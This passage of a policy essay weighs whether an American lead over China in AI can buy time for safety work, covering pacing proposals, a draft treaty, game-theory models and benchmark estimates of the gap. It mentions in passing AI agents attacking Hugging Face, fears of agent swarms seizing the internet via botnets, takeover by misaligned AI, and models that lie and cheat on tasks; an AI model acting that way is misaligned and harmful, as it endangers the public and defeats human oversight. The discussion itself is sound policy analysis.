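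By September he wanted more than a slight moderation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuous access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the companies train their models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen in this order.

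Of these steps, only coordination among the democracies clearly reduces a lead over China. Evaluators mainly make it possible to check promises, and an agreement with China would slow both sides.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use it to work on alignment. He did not think this in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so researchers can learn much more from a month of delay now. Amodei also thinks there is less time to waste, because he fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire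 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The average American lead of seven months is too short to allow even one extra year unless China slows too. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be used up by Amodei's year or two. His claim that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead is therefore easiest to defend if China takes part.

The one exception is when China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and algorithms. An early American slowdown then slows China as well and gives up almost nothing, as *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* notes. American companies could go as fast as China would have gone anyway. But this works only while American security is poor, and most advocates of a wide lead want to improve it.

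How much an extra year would reduce the risk is mostly a matter of judgement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bases a model on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and strict safety rules, which Gan treats as a twelve-month pause, reduce it to 40%. Given those figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13%.

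This would count as a great reduction, but the result follows largely from Gan's illustrative figures. A delay could also backfire in Gan's model. Dangerous AI systems remain in use during a slowdown, so if safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, going slower could just expose people to those systems for longer.

### Letting AI do the safety work

A year of human research may be the wrong unit for measuring a lead. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start out 3 to 9 months behind. They first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one, from roughly the same premises, in which the United States slows down.

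*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains how the company uses the time it gains. OpenBrain begins with Safer-1, a model its staff do not trust but can supervise because it thinks in English they can read. AI systems do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding, while the human researchers read and debate experiment reports and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe). Without the AI systems, the same work would take hundreds of top researchers many years. A lead of a few months could therefore be enough, if people can rely on research by AI they do not trust. Kokotajlo and Lifland call much of the scenario guesswork.

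If AI does the safety research, it also matters when the leader uses its lead. The roadmap, written for a company with limited time, recommends pausing only once the company's AI systems can take over both AI research and safety work. Better AI does more safety research per month, so a month of lead produces more research if the company saves it for later. The pause would use up most of the lead, leaving some because the AI systems would still need time after taking over.

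Amodei would start slowing now, since there is already plenty to learn from current models. Waiting would make each month of the pause more productive, but only if the company can control its models until the pause begins. The roadmap accepts some risk of losing control before then. That risk looks harder to accept after the Hugging Face incident, though none of the agents involved was close to being able to run a company's research on its own.

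### How much time political support buys

Other people connected with the AI Futures Project sort strategies by who is willing to slow down, using the labels Plan A to Plan D. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the same labels in a 2025 post. The table takes its definitions from *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the project, and the length of the lead in Plan C from the roadmap.

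| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement that each can verify | Around ten years |
| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | A lead of at least one year |
| C | The leading company, with little government involvement | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | A handful of employees, at a company whose leaders are unconcerned | Little or none |

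Plan B, also known as "burn the lead", is the purest form of the wide-margin argument. The US government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI that people can still control, and then use the lead to have that AI do alignment research. It would work with willing companies and sabotage those that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones, so even in this plan the lead would not come from export controls and good research alone.

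Marsh doubts that such a race can end well. The United States could force its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but years of hostile chip production would make it harder to verify.

Marsh thinks Plan A would at least halve the existential risk compared with Plan B, but rates it the least likely of the four plans to happen. The roadmap's outlook for Plan C is even worse, with a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. So some of the people who have worked out most carefully how to use a lead regard relying on one as a fallback for when no agreement is possible.

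### What the leader must have and know

The argument holds only if the leader has a lead longer than the safety work takes, knows how long that lead is, and is willing to use it. A shorter lead is still worth having, because in the race model every extra month makes the leader somewhat more careful. But if alignment takes ten years, a lead of one or two years cannot be enough, whatever else a government does.

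Uncertainty about the size of its lead shortens the delay a country can safely plan. Suppose a government believes its lead is between 4 and 12 months and is determined not to fall behind. It can then plan on only 4 months of delay, even if the true figure is 12. If it plans on 12 months and has only 4, it will lose first place long before the safety work is finished.

Secrecy makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. At moderate levels of risk, both firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short, because otherwise one can build up a lead before the other notices. A government that is slowing down will therefore want good intelligence on Chinese labs' unreleased models.

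Whether the United States would be willing to slow down depends partly on who governs, and Trump does not want to give up any of the lead. Even a willing government would have to deal with the race among American companies, where a lab that slows down on its own may have a rival only weeks behind.

In Gan's model, three labs racing one another take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule that was best for the labs as a group would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab followed that slower pace, the others would slow only partway to it, and the risk would fall much less.

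Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up.

A company could in theory slow down with no lead at all. The roadmap considers a developer that stops improving its models, lets its competitors overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety methods that it can pass on to whoever is ahead. This would also show governments that the company's fears were sincere. According to the roadmap, though, chief executives are unlikely to accept this plan, and competitors are unlikely to apply the methods properly. How cautious any other developer can be depends on how soon a competitor would catch up.

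## The case that no lead lasts, so restraint must be agreed

Fast catch-up is the view that followers match frontier abilities within months, whatever the leader does. People who hold it doubt that any country can stay far enough ahead to pay for caution. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rivals match the frontier within months.
2. Making very powerful AI safe takes longer than that.
3. Rivals will therefore overtake a leader that slows down alone before it finishes the safety work.
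4. So only mutual restraint buys enough time.

The argument depends on safety work taking longer than a lead lasts. If the work takes five years, a six-month lead gives the leader a tenth of the time it needs. A lead of 24 months, the most that Anthropic hopes for, would give it 40%. Someone who thinks the work takes four months has no reason to accept the conclusion. The conclusion also assumes that rivals can agree on restraint, and that this restraint would last longer than a lead.

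Few people argue for every step of this case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, come closest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the claims that leads are short and safety work is slow, but mainly to show that racing is not worthwhile. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby starts from the failure to hold China back. Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, relies on the difficulty of the safety work, and his argument would change little if the lead were ten years. The lab employees who signed a statement in July 2026 asserted little more than that slowing down alone would put anyone at too great a disadvantage.

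### Why a lead might be short

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in "around six months", which is close to the average gap in Epoch AI's data. If only the United States and China paused, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Because a pause by both countries would still depend on their lead over everyone else, MIRI wants nearly every country to join.

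Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect followers to stay close. If each improvement takes more compute and data than the last, the leader needs more of both for its next step than a follower needs to repeat the previous one. A follower can also distil the leader's models, or steal their weights and, if it has the skill to use them, catch up immediately. On a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months.

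They also describe how recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the gains shrink from one generation of AI to the next, which they treat as an open question. The question has become more pressing since they wrote, because AI now does much of the coding at the leading labs. The evidence that followers catch up within months comes mostly from a period when people wrote the code.

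Mallaby cited China's progress to argue for an agreement in an April 2026 article for The New York Times, written after he visited the country. According to The Wire China, he argues that American export controls on AI chips have failed, so the United States and China should make a deal on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Mallaby is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and discussed the same themes with a colleague in a CFR podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*.

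If the controls cannot keep China well behind, the United States gives up less by negotiating than it might think. But it also has less to offer, because a promise to relax the controls would matter little to a country that manages despite them. If the controls have failed, that is a reason to look for another policy, though it does not prove that a deal would work.

Mallaby has since suggested, in CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. He also argues that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict. If he is right about adoption, both countries would give up less by agreeing to slow frontier development, because each could keep expanding its use of existing models.

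### Why safety might take longer

MIRI's draft provides for a halt that could last decades. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Developers do not write an AI system's goals into it, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved easier problems either. In 2025, users could still write prompts that got past frontier models' safeguards, and the models still lied and cheated on tasks.

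Advocates of using a short lead answer that AI could do the safety research and get years of work done in months. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. An early system may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and one strong enough may be too dangerous to trust. The whole argument probably depends on this point, because the second premise may be false if such research proves reliable.

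Even then, some of the work would not go any faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, and technical alignment research by itself removes only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse by whoever controls the AI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Dealing with these requires laws, agreements between countries and changes in institutions, and better AI models do not make legislatures deliberate faster.

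People who make this case also argue that racing undermines technical safety work. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less about safety by the time any given level of ability arrives. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value, because they help only a developer who is able to stop when a model fails.

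The usual reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a slowdown would hold back their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the better arguments for racing. It is a stronger argument against a halt of several decades than against pacing.

### Why a long lead might not help either

A country with a ten-year lead could still lose control of what it builds. People often conflate this argument with the one about short leads, but the two need different replies. Tighter export controls would partly address the concern that the lead is too short, but not the concern that nobody, American or Chinese, will be able to control the system at the end of the race.

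Tegmark made this argument in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*, which attacked Amodei's entente strategy. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason was that he thought companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most alignment work trained language models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid of language models, memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun.

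He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company that might lose the race should want its competitors to be able to control what they build.

Tegmark's argument shows that a lead is no use for finishing first with a system nobody controls, but a lead might still be useful for delay. Tegmark thought beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for, so he allowed that time could help. His argument counts against using a lead to be cautious only if the control problem would take longer to solve than any lead could last, which is an extreme form of the catch-up argument's second premise.

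Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thought it could deliver almost everything people currently want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set binding safety standards for it, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. The standards would be numerical, and for AGI he wanted guarantees similar to those regulators require for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour. Until a company could supply such guarantees, it could not deploy AGI or develop a version that might prove uncontrollable.

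The proposal depends heavily on what "control" means. An AI agent that works alone for days might count as a tool if it reliably stopped when told to, but a regulator would need a way to tell whether it would stop. Nobody has a test that could support a figure like the one for jet engines. A well-behaved tool that is good at research could also help someone build a system that is not well behaved.

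Tegmark expected the United States and China to begin without a treaty, each adopting standards out of self-interest, and then to harmonise them and jointly press other countries to follow. This makes sense if both governments share his view of the danger, since neither gains by being first to build something it cannot control. If only one does, its restraint protects nobody, because the other could still build an AI that escapes and harms everyone.

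Two governments may still need an agreement even if both fear losing control of AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if they don't fear it enough to pause whatever the other does, both may prefer pausing together to racing, but each is afraid to pause alone.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what else follows from two beliefs that they think anyone who wants a race to superintelligence must hold. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, put their survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

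If a system can overpower any army, it can overpower the country that built it, so losing control would be at least as bad as losing the race. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep pace. That speed leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

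Katzke and Futerman also object to the idea of a safe margin. A rival that understands the stakes will try to steal the leader's work and, if that fails, may attack it. They think a rival would hold back only if it was unaware of the stakes, did not know how far the leader had got, or believed it could still win. A rival with good reason to believe it can win is close behind, so the leader has no margin to use.

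The trap applies only to people who hold both beliefs. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American politicians in 2024 wanted a general technological advantage over China, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. Most of the argument would not apply to a government that pursued this advantage but stopped well short of superintelligence. Amodei's entente strategy is more vulnerable to the argument because it explicitly seeks military superiority.

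Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue for an agreement. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table shows one country's payoffs in both games. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of the case for racing.

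| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 2 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only comparisons within a column mean anything. In the trust dilemma, suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. A country could therefore keep to an agreement even if it had serious doubts about its rival, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance would not need to be close to perfect.

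That result depends on the payoff from racing alone and winning. If it were 9 instead of 2, the country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So which game applies depends on whether a country should want to be the only one with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a democracy should, but Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war, lost control and tyranny at home make that outcome worse than a world where nobody has it.

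Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) updated the case in October in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that a race has at most one winner, which may not be the United States. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint could provoke a race. They warn against relaxing too soon even if alignment seems to succeed, and compare such complacency to how governments have come to assume that nuclear deterrence will always work. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers should count more as one line of argument than as separate support.

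### What lab employees asked for in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond what people can understand or control. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to pace automated AI development.

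The labs have not yet asked anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs want government-backed outside guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

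By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later the total had passed 1,300 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* roughly estimates, using headcounts from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind signed on the first day. Most of the staff therefore did not sign, though many of the most senior researchers did.

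Many people could agree on the statement because it leaves the hard questions open. It gives no figure for the length of a lead or the time that safety work needs. People with opposite strategies can also support it, since a democracy that wanted to use its lead to make time for safety work would also need tools for pacing its own companies. Among the signatories Zvi quotes, Leo Gao of OpenAI says that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down", while his colleague Dean Ball says only that there should be a plan in case that becomes necessary. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. MIRI estimates that a pact limited to those two would hold for a couple of years.

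Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected that it never mentions extinction, and that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories want time for, would be futile against a superintelligence that improves itself. Zvi replied that fewer people would have signed a stronger statement. The statement is good evidence that people at competing labs feel unable to slow down alone, but much weaker evidence for the kind of treaty MIRI wants.

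### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would stop AI from becoming more capable in general, while letting people go on using the models that already exist. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, to which they could later admit other powers. These are its main terms:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 elementary calculations. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of both.
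- **Chips.** Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on specific uses, such as self-driving cars, could continue.
- **Outsiders.** Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Against a project to build superintelligence they could use sanctions and, if those failed, other means of disruption.

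The draft treaty's limit on training is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about four times as many calculations as the treaty would allow. The treaty would also keep export controls, but the United States and China would apply them together against everyone outside it.

The halt would last until alignment researchers had a record of several years of solving the problems they set out to solve. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, forgo some benefits of AI, and create powers that a government could abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. They also accept that no government was ready to sign in 2025, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence and transparency.

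The draft takes its view of the danger from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that Soares and Yudkowsky argue at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that countries must enact one now. Scher and colleagues fill part of this gap by arguing that countries should act quickly because chips are spreading, nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, and a halt should come before AI can automate AI research. Halting before that point was easier in 2025. Once AI can automate AI research, they write, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

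Fast catch-up is also a problem for a treaty. If followers can reach the frontier quickly and cheaply, so can a member that cheats or a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over four years, and a single invention could make that happen sooner. Katzke and Futerman also concede that cheaper training would make an agreement harder to enforce. Close rivals may be less willing to sign, since Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest when two states are nearly level. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to stop the fall in computing needs, but it would have to restrain thousands of researchers in many countries. Existing chips would also remain in place, so a country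 that openly broke the treaty could move fast. A treaty that held for only four years would still provide eight times the six-month delay MIRI expects from an American pause, but the United States might have no lead left when it ended.

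## How large the lead is and how fast it closes

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones on public tests. On test suites that include unpublished questions, the gap was about six to eight months in the spring and summer. Both figures are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and both leave out unreleased models.

### The current estimates

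Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure. It uses the Progress Index, a score the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot first offered access to the model on October 23, and 64 days when it released the weights on November 4. Like Epoch AI's measure, the lag grows daily until a better model appears. It measures how long ago Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's level, not how long Moonshot will need to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led all models with a score of 368.

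The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer gaps. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its method, taken from school examinations, assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, so that the chance of the model solving the question is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

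On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, to be similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

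Both results are close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months during that period. Epoch AI's average of four months since January 2026 covers open-weight models from any country, so it is not a direct update of the seven-month figure.

### Kimi and Qwen against their American contemporaries

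Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, caused the biggest stir of 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The headline was an overstatement. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on only 12. So K3 trailed the best American model even on tests that Moonshot chose to publish. Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights came out.

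Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

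Three months later K3.1 Pro had closed much of the distance. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a separate score for comparing new releases, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 51.7 on extended coding, against 42.5 for Astra and 46.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On scientific computing it scored 38.1, against 68.1 for Astra and 63.3 for Opus. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

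Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights, so Raschka's comparison leaves the model out. Anthropic noted in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. If they continue, comparisons of open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

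### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lead probably depend most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use questions that are not public.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Intelligence Index, and gets figures much closer to DeepSeek's.

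| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | American model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yaroslavvb | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

The statistics are unlikely to explain much of this. Raschka's three-month figure is based on an index that also uses the examination method, as Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* (a comparison of open-weight models) explains.

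Public tests make followers look better because developers can train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, or practise on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern in software engineering. It scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, while GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

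Tuning to public tests may not be the whole explanation, because PortBench also demands different work. A model could really be good at fixing a reported bug and still be bad at rewriting a whole program. But Z.ai also placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Since two Chinese developers' models did so much worse on an unseen test than their claims suggested, Alibaba's claim for Qwen4-Max deserves some caution too.

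Saturation, where most models score close to the maximum, also hides differences. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Claude Mythos Preview 95.0% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, which uses high school competition problems that are now too easy to separate the two. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. SemiAnalysis deals with saturation by dividing the history of open models into eras and judging each era by its own benchmarks. The wording of the instructions can also affect scores. CAISI ran the tests above with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

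The same problem affects headlines that give the gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Small percentages can hide large differences near the top of a scale. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on one science test and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, which means DeepSeek's model gave two and a half times as many wrong answers.

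The lag also varies by subject. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old American model in cybersecurity, but six months behind overall. Using different cybersecurity tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

Rankings of publicly available models omit models that labs hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score with private models before releasing one that good.

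### Whether the gap has widened or narrowed

How fast the lead appears to be closing depends a great deal on the starting date. yaroslavvb's largest gap is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and by June 2026 the lag had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. The improvement is more modest if the comparison starts with R1, which DeepSeek released only a month after V3 and which Raschka puts 130 days behind. Over almost two years, the lag fell from there to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

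Other measures also suggest that the lead has narrowed somewhat. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year.

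CAISI's May evaluation, by contrast, showed the gap widening. The Decoder was sceptical because independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and because CAISI, as a government agency, may have a political agenda. Two months later, CAISI found a shorter gap for GLM-5.2, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The gap in months has probably narrowed a little since the start of 2025, but the gap in ability may not have narrowed at all. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so each month of lag now represents more progress than it used to.

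Signs of a reversal appeared in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, a gap expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all its computing access abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These are mostly expectations, and the next few Chinese releases will test them.

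### How followers catch up

Chinese labs would catch up somewhat even if they had no ideas of their own. Developers find better methods, and many of these spread, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese lab relied only on the falling compute requirement, it would need about 14 months to match the American lab's current ability (3^*t* = 3.5, with *t* in years).

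The measured lag is only about three to eight months, shorter than the rough estimate of 14 months. This may be partly because American labs spread their compute over many projects and a very large number of customers, so they do not put 3.5 times as much into each model. The remaining difference suggests that Chinese labs have also found other ways to save time, by borrowing or by invention.

Labs often borrow from each other legitimately. When a lab publishes a method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Even if the lab announces only that a new kind of model works, they learn where to look. Chinese labs can also study one another's open-weight models. By November 2025, CAISI had noted that more and more Chinese companies were becoming leading open-weight developers. If one falls behind, another can supply the next advance.

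There is also good evidence of invention, or at least of very capable engineering. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further instead of building a new model from scratch. In three months, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67%, while the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%. Moonshot seems to have trained the model to apply knowledge it already had, which is a quick way to gain ground on practical tasks. DeepSeek also competes on cost. Its V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI compared.

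Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs innovate but argues that this has not made up for their lack of chips, because finding better algorithms also takes compute.

### How much distillation explains

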